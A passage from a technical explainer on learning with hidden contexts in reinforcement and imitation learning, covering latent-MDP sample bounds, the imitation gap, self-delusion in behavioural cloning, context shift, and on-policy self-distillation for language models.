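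$$\frac{(SA/M)^M}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Enough data would eventually reveal the password, so the difficulty is not a bias in the strict sense. But for a robot or a hospital, a requirement of this size may be just as limiting.

The bound is exponential in the number of contexts but not in the length of the episode, which left open whether the amount of data needed must also grow exponentially with episode length. Kwon, Mannor and colleagues (2024) showed in *RL in Latent MDPs is Tractable* that it need not, provided the number of contexts is small and fixed. Their algorithm keeps all the models that fit the data reasonably well. It looks for a context-blind policy for which two of these models make clearly different predictions, then collects episodes to distinguish them, switching between policies at up to $2M-1$ points in an episode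 and sometimes inserting a random action. It discards the models that no longer fit and stops when the remaining models make nearly the same predictions for every context-blind policy. Kwon and colleagues prove that if the predictions are close enough for these policies, they are also close for history-dependent ones.

Their result needs no assumption that the contexts are easy to distinguish, but the numbers are enormous. The leading factor in the number of episodes is

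$$\big(M^4 S^6 A^4 H^7\big)^{2M-1}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps per episode. For two contexts, ten states, two actions and 50 steps, this is about $10^{61}$. There are only about $10^{15}$ possible sequences of 50 actions. The new bound becomes the smaller one for much longer episodes. At 500 steps, it is about $10^{82}$, compared with $10^{150}$ action sequences. "Tractable" here describes how the requirement grows and does not mean that anyone could run the algorithm with its guarantees.

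### Cluster, explore, classify and exploit

Practical methods need problems with more helpful structure than the password. Hallak and colleagues assume that episodes are long enough to reveal their contexts. Their scheme processes episodes in batches and has four parts:

1. Cluster all earlier episodes into $M$ groups with similar transitions, and estimate one model for each group.
2. Explore at the start of each new episode, for example by choosing actions at random.
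3. Classify the episode by comparing its first transitions with the models.
4. Exploit the chosen model for the rest of the episode.

The analysis gives an upper limit on the loss compared with an agent that knows the context. Let an episode have $T$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and let the exploration take $T_{EC}$ steps. The clustering fails with probability $\delta_1$, and the classification fails with probability $\delta_2$. Errors in a correctly chosen model cost at most $\zeta$. The expected loss per episode is then at most

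$$(1-\delta_1)\big[\delta_2 T + (1-\delta_2)(\zeta + T_{EC})\big] + \delta_1 T$$

The formula assigns a loss of one full episode to a failure of either kind and a loss of $\zeta + T_{EC}$ to a success. Suppose an episode has 2,000 steps, of which 600 are exploration, with $\delta_1 = 0.01$, $\delta_2 = 0.05$ and $\zeta = 20$. The limit is then 702 points, and exploration accounts for 564 of them. Better clustering would hardly reduce the limit. Shorter exploration would reduce it more, but would also increase the risk of misclassification.

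For a simple version of the scheme, the bound on that risk is proportional to $M e^{S - T_{EC}D^2/4}$, where $D$ is the smallest difference between two contexts' transition probabilities, summed over next states. With 100 states and $D = 0.5$, the exponent is positive until the agent has explored for 1,600 steps, so the bound gives no useful limit on the risk for shorter explorations. Hallak and colleagues describe their solutions as preliminary, and a less crude classifier could do better.

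They also tested how long an episode must be for the clustering to work. In a simulation with five contexts, 100 states and two actions, the clustering failed for episodes of fewer than 4,000 steps and almost always succeeded at 8,000, an average of 40 steps for each combination of state and action. When the episodes were too short, adding more episodes did not help. A hospital with millions of short patient records could have this problem, since each record may contain too little to show which group the patient belongs to.

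### How different the contexts have to be

Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, work out how long episodes must be if every step provides some evidence about the context. They assume that, for every state and action, the distributions of the next state in any two contexts are at least $\delta$ apart in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. At $[0,2]$, for example, the distance between the robot's two contexts is $0.70 - 0.05 = 0.65$. The grid as a whole doesn't meet the condition, since most moves have the same result in both contexts, and the password problem doesn't meet it either.

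Under this assumption, an agent that knows the models and picks the most probable context after $n$ steps is wrong with probability at most $M e^{-\delta^2 n/2}$. The number of steps needed to make this bound small depends much less on the number of contexts than on how hard the two most similar ones are to tell apart. With five contexts and $\delta = 0.2$, about 310 steps bring the error below 1%. Doubling the number of contexts raises this to about 345 steps, while halving $\delta$ instead raises it to about 1,240.

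The same quantity determines whether the agent can learn the models efficiently in the first place. Chen and colleagues prove that learning from a polynomial number of episodes requires an episode length of at least the order of

$$\frac{\log(M/\varepsilon)}{\delta^2}$$

and that slightly longer episodes are enough. Hallak's analysis needs time to visit every state and action repeatedly. This threshold doesn't, because every step is informative wherever the agent happens to be.

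Separation helps less with planning. Chen and colleagues' planner plans over complete histories for the first part of an episode, then estimates the context and follows that context's optimal policy. It is still slow because there are so many histories, and Chen and colleagues prove that computing even an approximately optimal value is NP-hard for separated contexts.

### Learning the context afterwards, or getting a hint

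Sometimes the learner finds out the context only after the episode ends. A laboratory may identify a patient's infection after the treatment has ended, or an agent in a maze may find out where the goal was. The learner can then keep separate counts of transitions and rewards for each context and estimate each context's model directly. This makes the password problem easy, because after an episode in context 1, the learner knows that a dead end at the first step means the first action was wrong.

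Kwon and colleagues gave the first guarantee for this case in 2021. Their measure of regret is the shortfall compared with the best policy that can't see the context, so it leaves out the unavoidable cost of blindness. With $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, the total regret is at most of the order of

$$H^{3/2}\,S\,\sqrt{MAK}$$

if the learner can solve the planning problem. The average regret per episode therefore falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, and doubling the number of contexts only doubles the number of episodes needed to reach a given average.

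In *Horizon-Free and Variance-Dependent Reinforcement Learning for Latent Markov Decision Processes*, Zhou, Wang and Du (2023) prove a regret bound that barely depends on episode length when the total reward per episode is at most 1. For large $K$, the bound is proportional to $\sqrt{M\Gamma SAK}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $\Gamma$ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on $\sqrt{MSAK}$ in the worst case. In a maze with four possible next positions, the two bounds differ by a factor of two.

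A hint before the episode is not necessarily as useful as information afterwards, even though the agent can act on it. *Prospective Side Information for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2023) studies a signal that reveals a little about the context, such as a few facts about a new user of a dialogue system. The signal removes the exponential dependence on the number of contexts, but the regret then grows as $K^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of episodes. No algorithm can avoid this unless the number of episodes is exponential in the number of contexts. After a million episodes, $K^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $\sqrt{K}$ is 1,000.

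While exploring, the algorithm ignores the hint when choosing actions. The hint then works like information revealed after the episode, which the learner can use to estimate the models. After exploring, the algorithm switches to a policy that acts on the hint. Regret is usually measured against the best policy that uses the hint, so the exploration phase incurs high regret.

A learner that gets no hint about the context and isn't told it afterward has to infer it from models that it is still estimating. In 2021, Kwon and colleagues simulated problems with seven contexts, 15 states, three actions and 30 steps per episode. A learner that was told the context after each episode converged to the optimal policy. Another learner inferred the context from its current models and then used that inference to update them. It did just as well when it started from a good estimate, but it settled on wrong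 models and a worse policy when it started from a random one. The wrong models led it to assign episodes to the wrong contexts, which reinforced the errors in the models.

### Using recent history instead of a full belief

Many practical agents avoid computing beliefs and give the policy a short record of recent events. Jin and colleagues use the smallest possible record, the previous action and its reward. This works if the hidden state changes slowly and different states give different rewards. It fails in one of their examples, where option 0 gives a reward of 0.4 in two different states, while option 1 gives 0.3 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The best choice depends on the state, but the agent can't identify the state from option 0's reward. It can do so by trying both options in quick succession, though this means sometimes choosing the worse one. In simulations, this probing helped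 unless the rewards were noisy, the states gave similar pairs of rewards, or the state changed between the two trials.

Robots that infer friction or payload from their recent motion have an advantage over the learners in the hardness results because they train in a simulator that provides the physical parameters of every episode. Their training therefore resembles the case where the learner finds out the context after the episode. In simulation, Kumar and colleagues' legged robot, trained this way, closed about four fifths of the gap in success rate between a policy with no information about the context and one given the true parameters.

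## Copying an expert who can see the context

Imitation learning needs no reward estimates, because the student learns to copy an expert's actions. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, the student fits a model that predicts the expert's action from the recorded situation. The robots described earlier that learn from a teacher with privileged information use variants of this method. But an expert who sees the context may act differently in situations that look identical to the student, and then the student cannot reproduce the expert's policy, even with unlimited records.

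### What the student learns

Let $z$ be everything the student sees when it acts, which may be the current state alone or the state and the history. Let $P(u|z)$ be the share of context $u$ among the training situations that look like $z$, and let $\pi_E(a|s,u)$ be the expert's policy. Training pushes the student's policy $\pi(a|z)$ towards the expert's. The usual measure of the distance between two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

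$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_a q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$$

which is zero only if they are equal. Minimising it amounts to giving the expert's recorded actions as high a probability as possible.

Now average the expert's policy over the contexts that are compatible with what the student sees:

$$\bar\pi(a|z) = \sum_u P(u|z)\,\pi_E(a|s,u)$$

The student's average divergence from the expert then splits into two parts:

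$$\sum_u P(u|z)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_E(\cdot|s,u)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|z)\big) = \sum_u P(u|z)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_E(\cdot|s,u)\,\|\,\bar\pi(\cdot|z)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(\bar\pi(\cdot|z)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|z)\big)$$

To prove this, we write $\log(\pi_E/\pi)$ as $\log(\pi_E/\bar\pi) + \log(\bar\pi/\pi)$ and average over contexts and expert actions. The second logarithm does not depend on $u$, and the expert's actions have distribution $\bar\pi$ once we average over contexts, so the average of this logarithm is the last divergence.

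The last term is zero when the student's policy is $\bar\pi$, so a perfectly trained student learns $\bar\pi$. The other term on the right does not contain the student's policy, so training cannot reduce it. It equals the conditional mutual information $I(a;u|z)$, which measures how much the expert's action reveals about the context to someone who already knows $z$. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, state the result in this form for language models and add that $\bar\pi$ is on average at least as random as the expert's policy. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) proved an earlier version for students that see only part of the state. The imitation gap is the shortfall that results when a student copies an expert who sees more.

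On the first pull of the two-lever example, the expert pulls lever A in context A and lever B in context B, so $\bar\pi$ pulls each lever half the time. The irreducible loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, the largest possible with two equally likely contexts.

Some students minimise the squared difference between their action and the expert's, as the humanoid robot in *VIRAL* did. Such a student learns the average of the expert's actions instead of a mixture of them. If an expert driver passes an obstacle on the left in half the episodes and on the right in the other half, for reasons the student can't see, the average steering angle leads straight into the obstacle.

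### How a good expert can produce a bad copy

The doctors in the earlier treatment example gave a drug to 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones, and 79.25% of their patients survived. A student that copies them without seeing severity learns to give the drug to half of all patients at random, and 76.25% survive. Copying the doctors' frequencies makes the student miss its best available policy, which is to treat everyone. That policy requires no knowledge of severity, and 82.5% of patients survive under it.

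In a single decision, the copy's expected reward is the average of what the expert's rule for each context would earn if used in every context, so the copy does at least as well as the worst of these rules. Over several steps, it can do worse than all of them. Suppose that in the two-lever example, a wrong pull ends the episode and three right pulls in a row earn 10 points. An agent that always pulls A succeeds in half of all episodes and earns 5 points on average, as does one that always pulls B. A copy without memory picks A or B with equal probability at each pull, so it succeeds in only one episode in eight and earns 1.25 points on average.

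An agent that copies an expert also doesn't learn to look for information that the expert never needed. Suppose the ten rewards stay hidden until the end of the episode, but the agent can give up one pull to switch on a lamp that shows which lever pays. The best policy switches on the lamp first and earns 9. The expert never switches it on, so $\bar\pi$ gives that action probability zero, and the copy earns 5.

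Meher, He and colleagues (2026), in *Racing the Clock*, observed this effect in robots searching simulated homes for objects of a given type. One planning expert knew where every object was and only had to choose a route. A second did not know what was in rooms it hadn't entered and had to decide which were worth searching. The first expert found more objects, but the model trained to copy it did worse than the model trained to copy the second. With a budget of 2,000 steps, the first expert's student found 65.5% of reachable objects and the second's found 72.7%. Both students had the same architecture, training scenes and number of examples. The test covered only ten homes, though the second expert's student also did better on average at every smaller budget tested.

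*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* proposes that students imitate only where they can in principle reproduce the teacher's policy, and otherwise learn from rewards by trial and error. The method needs a reward signal, which many imitation problems lack.

### When a copy takes its own actions for the expert's

Giving the student a memory should help, because the history contains evidence about the context. However, $P(u|z)$ comes from the expert's episodes. If $z$ includes past actions, they are evidence about the context during training, because the expert could see the context when choosing them. When the student acts by itself, the past actions in $z$ are its own and provide no evidence about the context.

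*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls the resulting error a self-delusion. In its smallest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows which is which always opens the one with the prize. A model fitted to the expert's records correctly predicts that the box the expert opens will contain the prize. If the model picks a box at random, it still predicts the prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half.

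In the expert's records for the two-lever example, every episode has ten pulls of the same lever, and every pull pays. The rule "repeat the last pull" fits these records perfectly. A copy that learns this rule guesses once and then repeats its guess, so it scores 10 in half of all episodes and 0 in the rest, or 5 on average. The rule "repeat the last pull if it paid, otherwise switch" fits the records just as well and earns 9.5 on average. The records give no reason to prefer it, because every recorded pull paid. The first copy averages 5 points less than the expert, but only half a point of that gap is unavoidable without seeing the context, and the other 4.5 points are bias.

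With noisy rewards, exact reasoning from the records can lead to the same behaviour. After a history $h$, a perfectly trained copy weighs the contexts by

$$P_{\text{copy}}(u|h) \propto \rho(u)\,\rho_0^u(s_0)\prod_i \pi_E(a_i|s_i,u)\,P^u(s_{i+1},r_i|s_i,a_i)$$

The factor $\pi_E(a_i|s_i,u)$ belongs there if the expert chose the actions. If the student chose them, the correct belief is the one given earlier, which leaves it out. Suppose the right lever pays with probability 0.9 and the wrong one with probability 0.1. The copy pulls A and gets nothing. Its belief then depends on how often the expert used to pull the wrong lever:

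| Expert's error rate | Copy's probability that A is right | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.31 | 0.10 |

The better the expert, the more weight the copy gives to its own guess. Further failures may not correct a wrong guess, because each new pull of A also counts as evidence for A. Let $e$ be the expert's error rate and $q$ the probability that a reward misleads, both below one half. While the copy favours the wrong lever, its own pulls add an average of $(1-2e)\log\frac{1-e}{e}$ per step to the log-odds of that lever, and the rewards subtract $(1-2q)\log\frac{1-q}{q}$. Both expressions have the same form and shrink as $e$ or $q$ grows, so the wrong belief can sustain itself if $e < q$ and fades if $e > q$. When the two rates are close, a small change in either can decide whether the copy recovers.

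In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) found such sharp transitions in simulations with five levers and noisy feedback. The copy eventually matched the expert on one side of the boundary, but on the other it repeated its first choice indefinitely and was still right only one time in five after 2,000 pulls. Ortega and colleagues also used five levers, with an expert who pulled the best one 60% of the time. By the same calculation, the copy's own pulls add 0.90 per step to the log-odds of a wrong lever, while the rewards subtract only 0.38. The copy settled on a wrong lever in two of the three twenty-pull runs they show.

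In *Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Vuorio, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) trained a recurrent neural network on the same five-lever problem. They drew new expert episodes for every update, so the network could not run short of data. Its policy closely matched the one implied by the formula for $P_{\text{copy}}$, including the self-delusion.

Swamy and colleagues cite reports of this symptom in self-driving cars from 2006 onwards, in which learned driving policies repeat their last steering, braking or acceleration command. *Causal confounds in sequential decision making* (Swamy, 2022) describes one possible result, a car that starts to turn and keeps turning in circles. Vuorio and colleagues give a more dangerous example. A human driver who has heard the weather forecast slows down for ice that the car's sensors can't detect. A policy that copies this driver and happens to be going fast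 may treat its own speed as evidence that there is no ice.

### Treating one's own actions as interventions

The repair is to drop the expert's factor from the belief. In causal terms, the student treats its past actions as interventions, $do(a)$, and learns about the context only from what followed them. It then acts as the expert would, averaged over the corrected belief:

$$\pi_{\text{int}}(a|h) = \sum_u P\big(u\,|\,do(a_0),\dots,do(a_{t-1}),\,s_0,r_0,\dots,s_t\big)\;\pi_E(a|s_t,u)$$

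On the two levers, this student earns 9.5, as much as the best history-dependent policy. In the three runs that Ortega and colleagues show, students repaired this way tried several levers and were mostly pulling the best one by the end.

The repaired policy is still not always the best one. It picks each action with the probability that the expert would have picked it, so an agent that is 90% sure of lever B still pulls A about a tenth of the time, whereas a reward-maximiser would always pull B. It also never switches on the lamp. Vuorio and colleagues note that adapting quickly to a new context may require behaviour the expert never demonstrated.

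Swamy and colleagues give two conditions under which a student with a memory can match the expert's average reward per step in long episodes. The history must eventually identify the context, and the student must be able to recover from the mistakes it makes before then. The two-lever example meets both, since only the first pull is a guess. In the version where a wrong pull ends the episode, the student cannot recover, so even a student with a perfect memory succeeds only half the time.

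Meeting the conditions is not enough for behavioural cloning, which trains the student only on the expert's episodes. Its bound on the long-run shortfall adds up the errors from every step, including the early ones that no student can avoid, and Swamy and colleagues prove that the shortfall reaches this bound in some problems. If the student instead trains on situations it reaches itself, the bound depends on its eventual error in matching the expert and on how much reward it loses while recovering from a mistake.

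Further experiments used two simulated walking robots whose expert knew the target speed. One student could see only whether it was above or below the target, and the other was not told the target until step 200. Students trained by cloning the expert performed worse when given the last five steps of history than when given only the current state. Students trained on situations they reached themselves showed no such sharp decline.

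### Which data make the repair possible

The most direct method lets the student act and asks the expert, at every step, what it would have done. DAgger, an imitation algorithm from 2010, works this way and was meant to teach students to recover from their errors. Ortega and colleagues show that it also removes self-delusion. The history contains the student's own actions, which carry no information about the context, and the student learns to predict what an expert who knows the context would do next. They call this counterfactual teaching because the student's score depends on the probability it gave to the action the expert would have taken, not on the action the student took.

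The method needs an expert who is available throughout training. A simulator can provide one for a robot, but a hospital's old records don't show what the doctor would have done after a different first dose. Ortega and colleagues explain that recorded episodes can't replace the expert because, if the student's first action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the record no longer applies. Another record may begin with the student's action, but it may come from a different context. Even a dataset containing every possible sequence of events would have this problem.

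Vuorio and colleagues show that additional assumptions can take the expert's place. They distinguish three cases:

1. Demonstrations alone suffice if every episode is so long and varied that each state and action keeps recurring. One can then estimate, episode by episode, how the environment responds and how the expert behaves, and see which responses go with which behaviour.
2. If the expert is too consistent for that, the student can explore the environment itself. It learns from its own episodes how the contexts differ, uses this knowledge to infer the context of each recorded episode, and then clones the expert separately for each inferred context.
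3. If neither works, for example because the expert visits only states where every context looks alike, the student has to question the expert as it acts.

The first case does not apply to the two levers, because the expert never pulls the wrong one, but the second does. The student learns from random pulls that there are two kinds of episode, and can then assign each expert episode to one of them by which lever gave the reward.

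The first case is a narrow exception to the claim by Swamy and colleagues that preventing latching, their name for endlessly repeating past actions, requires interaction with the environment. It is narrow because good experts rarely try everything. All three methods also rely on the context leaving some trace in what the student observes. If the context is a goal that only the expert knows, such as a passenger's destination, the student can't discover it by driving.

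### Noise that the expert doesn't see either

So far, the expert has known and used the hidden variable. Records may also contain disturbances that the expert neither saw nor wanted, and these need a different remedy. In Swamy's example, a pilot tries to fly a drone in a straight line through persistent wind, but the recorded path swerves. A student that copies the swerves will fly worse than the pilot, because the wind will push it off course as well.

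A small calculation shows how far this can mislead a student. Let $s_1$ be the drone's distance from its line, with variance 1. At each step the pilot steers back by half the current distance, but a gust $n$, with variance 0.25 and independent of $s_1$, adds the same push to two successive movements. After the first, the distance is $s_2 = 0.5\,s_1 + n$. The second recorded movement is $a_2 = -0.5\,s_2 + n$. A student that fits a line to predict $a_2$ from $s_2$ finds the slope

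$$-0.5 + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s_2,n)}{\mathrm{Var}(s_2)} = -0.5 + \frac{0.25}{0.5} = 0$$

It concludes that the pilot does not steer back at all.

Statisticians handle such noise with an instrument, a variable that affects the input of a prediction but is unrelated to the noise. The earlier position $s_1$ qualifies here because it influences $s_2$ and preceded the gust. The ratio $\mathrm{Cov}(a_2,s_1)/\mathrm{Cov}(s_2,s_1)$ is $-0.25/0.5 = -0.5$, the pilot's true rule. Swamy points out that the order of time provides this instrument automatically. However, the noise has to be short-lived, since a wind that blew throughout the episode would already have affected $s_1$.

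The student wants to recover how the expert responded to a hidden context that the expert could see, but to remove the influence of hidden noise. Real records can contain both because logs are imperfect and experts know only some of what the logs omit (Shao, 2025, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*). In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) use the history as information about what the expert saw, and its earlier parts as instruments against the noise. Their method did better than earlier causal imitation methods on simulated control tasks.

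History doesn't help the student if the expert sees a variable that takes a fresh value at every step and the student never sees it, as with the shop manager's hidden factor. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues study this case in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*. They prove that if such a variable can affect both rewards and transitions, then for any set of records in which every action and outcome has some probability, there is a possible environment where every policy available to the student does worse than the expert. So no student can be sure of matching the expert from the records alone.

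### When the expert worked in different contexts

Even a learner that can see the context may be unable to learn from records that omit it. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) considers a learner that observes $u$ in each of its own episodes and can practise in the environment, at first without rewards. It also has records from an optimal expert, but these omit the contexts. For example, a hospital could know the details of its own patients but use shared data from which those details were removed for privacy.

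The learner wants a context-aware policy, but the records show only how often the expert took each action in each state, averaged over contexts. Let $d^\pi(s,a|u)$ be the discounted share of time that policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$ when the context is $u$. Contexts have distribution $\rho_e$ in the expert's records and $\rho_o$ where the learner acts. If the two differ, there is context shift. The ambiguity set $\Upsilon$ contains every deterministic policy that would give the learner the same frequencies as the records show:

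$$\Upsilon = \Big\{\pi : \sum_u \rho_o(u)\,d^{\pi}(s,a|u) = \sum_u \rho_e(u)\,d^{\pi_E}(s,a|u)\ \text{ for all } s,a\Big\}$$

Theorem 1 covers the case without context shift. For every policy in $\Upsilon$, some reward function makes that policy optimal and the expert's policy suboptimal, so a learner that doesn't see rewards can't rule out any of them. In the two-lever example, the records contain equal numbers of all-A and all-B episodes. The policies "pull the lever that matches the context" and "pull the other lever" both reproduce these frequencies, but the first earns 10 and the second earns 0. A learner that picks one of the two at random for each episode earns 5 on average. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove a general guarantee of this kind for random choice from $\Upsilon$.

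Unequal context frequencies can resolve the ambiguity. If context A occurs in 70% of episodes, 70% of the recorded episodes are all-A. Pulling the opposite lever would make only 30% of episodes all-A, so the learner can reject that policy.

This reasoning assumes there is no context shift. Suppose context A made up 30% of the expert's episodes but makes up 70% of the learner's. The expert pulls only A in 30% of the recorded episodes. With a deterministic policy, the learner can match that 30% only by pulling A in context B and B in context A, which is the worst possible policy because it earns nothing.

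Theorem 2 generalises the example. It applies when the context does not affect the transitions, there are at least as many contexts as actions, and the shift may be of any size. Two expert policies then exist that can produce identical records, and each is optimal under one reward function and the worst possible under another. The learner can't tell from the records alone which policy produced them.

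Tennenholtz and colleagues produced such a failure in a simulated recommender system that chose ten documents at a time for users with 20 hidden traits. The learner had 100 episodes from an expert who saw the traits. In the expert's records, the trait averages ranged from 0.27 for the first trait to 0.71 for the last. The researchers then shifted the averages among the learner's users in steps until they were reversed, from 0.71 for the first trait to 0.27 for the last. Without a shift, pure imitation reached the optimal score. The score fell as the shift grew, and at full reversal the learned policy was catastrophic, although it had matched the expert by the learner's own measure. The researchers chose these distributions to make the shift severe and don't present them as realistic.

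Knowing a limit on the shift helps the learner tell the right policy from its opposite. For example, the learner may know that the odds of each context differ by a factor of at most 1.2 between the two settings. If 70% of its own episodes are in context A, then between 66% and 74% of the expert's must be too. Records in which 68% of episodes are all-A therefore fit the right policy and rule out the opposite one.

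### When only the transitions depend on the context

Theorem 3 covers the opposite case, in which the context affects the transitions but not the rewards. Every policy in $\Upsilon$ is then optimal, provided that every context the learner meets also occurs in the expert's records. If the reward depends only on the state and action, a policy's average return is a sum of rewards weighted by the frequencies of states and actions. Two policies with the same frequencies therefore have the same return, so the learner does as well as the expert.

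As printed, however, the theorem needs a further condition, because matching the expert's return is optimal only if the best achievable average return is no higher under the learner's distribution of contexts than under the expert's. Suppose a robot can reach a goal in contexts 1 and 2 but not in context 3, and that these made up 20%, 20% and 60% of the expert's episodes. The expert reached the goal 40% of the time. The learner faces the same contexts in 40%, 40% and 20% of episodes. A policy that goes to the goal in context 1 and avoids it in context 2 also reaches it 40% of the time, and can match the records exactly, but the best policy reaches it 80% of the time. If the two distributions were exchanged, $\Upsilon$ would be empty, because the learner could not reach the goal as often as the expert did. The proof wrongly treats a policy that equals the expert's best return under one distribution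 as optimal under the other. The conclusion holds if there is no shift, or if the best achievable average return is the same under both distributions.

An experiment on a 15-by-15 grid fits this narrower version. The agent had to reach a goal and avoid a mine, and the expert's records left out where the walls were. Changing how often each arrangement of walls occurred had little effect on the learner's final score. Presumably the agent could reach the goal under any arrangement, so the best possible return hardly changed.

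### Corrective trajectory sampling

A learner that can observe rewards in its own episodes could ignore the expert and learn by trial and error, but the expert's records might speed this up. A common approach subtracts a penalty from the reward when the learner's state and action frequencies differ from the expert's. Under context shift, this penalises the right policy. In the two-lever example, a learner that should pull A in 70% of its episodes would be penalised for not matching the expert's 30%.

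Tennenholtz and colleagues avoid this by reweighting the records, a procedure they call corrective trajectory sampling. Each recorded episode has a single context, so giving some episodes more weight has the same effect as changing the distribution of contexts. The learner maximises

$$E[\text{return}] - \lambda\,\min_w D\big(d^\pi,\,d_w\big)$$

where $d^\pi$ contains its own frequencies, $d_w$ contains the expert's when recorded episode $i$ has weight $w_i$, $D$ measures the difference between them, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. In each round, the learner collects new episodes, tries many weightings of the records, keeps the one that brings the expert's frequencies closest to its own, and updates its policy using the reward minus the remaining penalty. In the lever example, weights of 7/3 for the all-A episodes and 3/7 for the all-B episodes turn the expert's 30% into 70%,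 and the penalty on the right policy disappears.

So does the penalty on the opposite policy, which matches the records without any reweighting. The learner has to use the rewards to choose between the two, and the records help only by discouraging behaviour that no mixture of expert episodes could explain. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method gets within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum of this objective after on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ samples. They leave open whether the records make learning any faster.

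Their experiments study this problem in the recommender system and in four simulated care tasks, in which a robot feeds, dresses, bathes or gives a drink to a disabled person. In the care tasks, the context is the person's sex, body size, impairment and preferences about touch. In the learner's setting, 30% of the people are male and 20% have a tremor. In one of the shifted populations used for the expert's records, 80% are male and 70% have a tremor. Each person in the records was drawn from a shifted population with probability 0.3 in the mild condition and 0.8 in the severe one. With this shifted population, 60% of the people in the severe condition's records have a tremor, three times the share in the learner's setting.

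In the dressing, feeding and drinking tasks, the robot's success rate depended strongly on the size of the shift. The published curves, averaged over five runs per condition, show that using the records led to better policies than reinforcement learning alone on all four tasks, even without the correction, and that the correction could improve the results considerably. In the recommender system, the corrected method also made good use of the records under a strong shift, where pure imitation had failed. In the care tasks, however, the comparison with reinforcement learning alone favors the records, because the expert had trained with a reward for getting closer to the goal and the learners had not. Part of the benefit of the records may therefore come from restoring that guidance.

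## Language models taught by a teacher that sees the answer

A language model can learn by imitating an expert that has more information but no more skill. In on-policy self-distillation, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in January 2026, the same model serves as student and teacher. Both receive a maths problem, but the teacher also receives a written reference solution. The student gets feedback on every word it writes, whereas in reinforcement learning it usually learns only whether its final answer was right. The method also doesn't require a larger model as the teacher. Because the reference solution is privileged information, one would expect an imitation gap. Experiments from 2026 show signs of one, along with large effects that have other causes.

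### How the model teaches itself

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws one. The Qwen3 models used in most of these experiments have a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, describe a round of training step by step:

1. The student receives the problem $x$ and writes an attempt $y$ of up to 1,024 tokens.
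2. The teacher, a copy of the model with its original weights, receives the problem, the reference solution $u$ and the student's attempt. It writes nothing, but computes its own next-token probabilities at every position of the attempt.
3. The training algorithm adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The teacher stays as it was.

With $y_{<t}$ for the text before position $t$ and $T$ for the length of the attempt, the student minimises

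$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_E(\cdot|x,u,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\big)$$

The parts correspond to those of a contextual MDP as follows.

| Contextual MDP | Self-distillation |
|---|---|
| State | The problem and the text so far |
| Action | The next token |
| Context | The reference solution |
| Expert | The model with the solution |
| Learner | The model without the solution |
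| Reward | Whether the final answer is right (not used in training) |

The method resembles DAgger, so it should likewise prevent the student from mistaking its own actions for the expert's. The imitation gap remains because the student learns an average of the teacher's predictions over the solutions it cannot tell apart.

A robot that fails to climb learns something about its context from the failure. When the student is a language model, each action only adds a token to the text and nothing outside the model responds, so the student can learn about the solution only by working on the problem.

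### Where the solution helps the teacher

To measure how much the solution helps, Hossain and colleagues cut off student attempts after 10% to 90% of their length and had the model continue them with different extra information. The table gives the share of continuations that reached the right answer for models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Failed attempts include those that reached the length limit without an answer.

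| Extra information | Failed attempts, 1.7B | Failed attempts, 4B | Successful attempts, 1.7B | Successful attempts, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the student) | 37% | 50% | 95% | 97% |
| Reference solution (the teacher) | 77% | 67% | 99% | 99% |
| Final answer only | 61% | 59% | 98% | 98% |
| Solution with the answer removed | 59% | 57% | 95% | 95% |
| Solution to another problem | 32% | 37% | 91% | 93% |

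The teacher has a large advantage on failed attempts and almost none on successful ones. Some solutions with the answer removed still mentioned it elsewhere. Without the problems those solutions belong to, the recovery rates fall to 51% and 50%, so the reasoning without the answer hardly helped the 4-billion-parameter model.

Most training happens in cases where the student can't match the teacher. Only 28% of the smaller model's training attempts and 31% of the larger model's reached the right answer, and most of the others hit the length limit.

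Hossain and colleagues therefore changed which attempts the student learns from. Their method, OASIS, samples eight attempts per problem, checks the final answers and trains only on the shortest correct attempt. It skips problems with no correct attempt, which were about half of all problems. The teacher receives another of the student's attempts at the same problem, usually a failed one, instead of a reference solution. The table shows the gain over the untrained model in percentage points, averaged over three maths competitions.

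| Method | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard self-distillation | 3.05 | 1.98 | 0.14 |
| OASIS | 3.64 | 3.84 | 3.19 |

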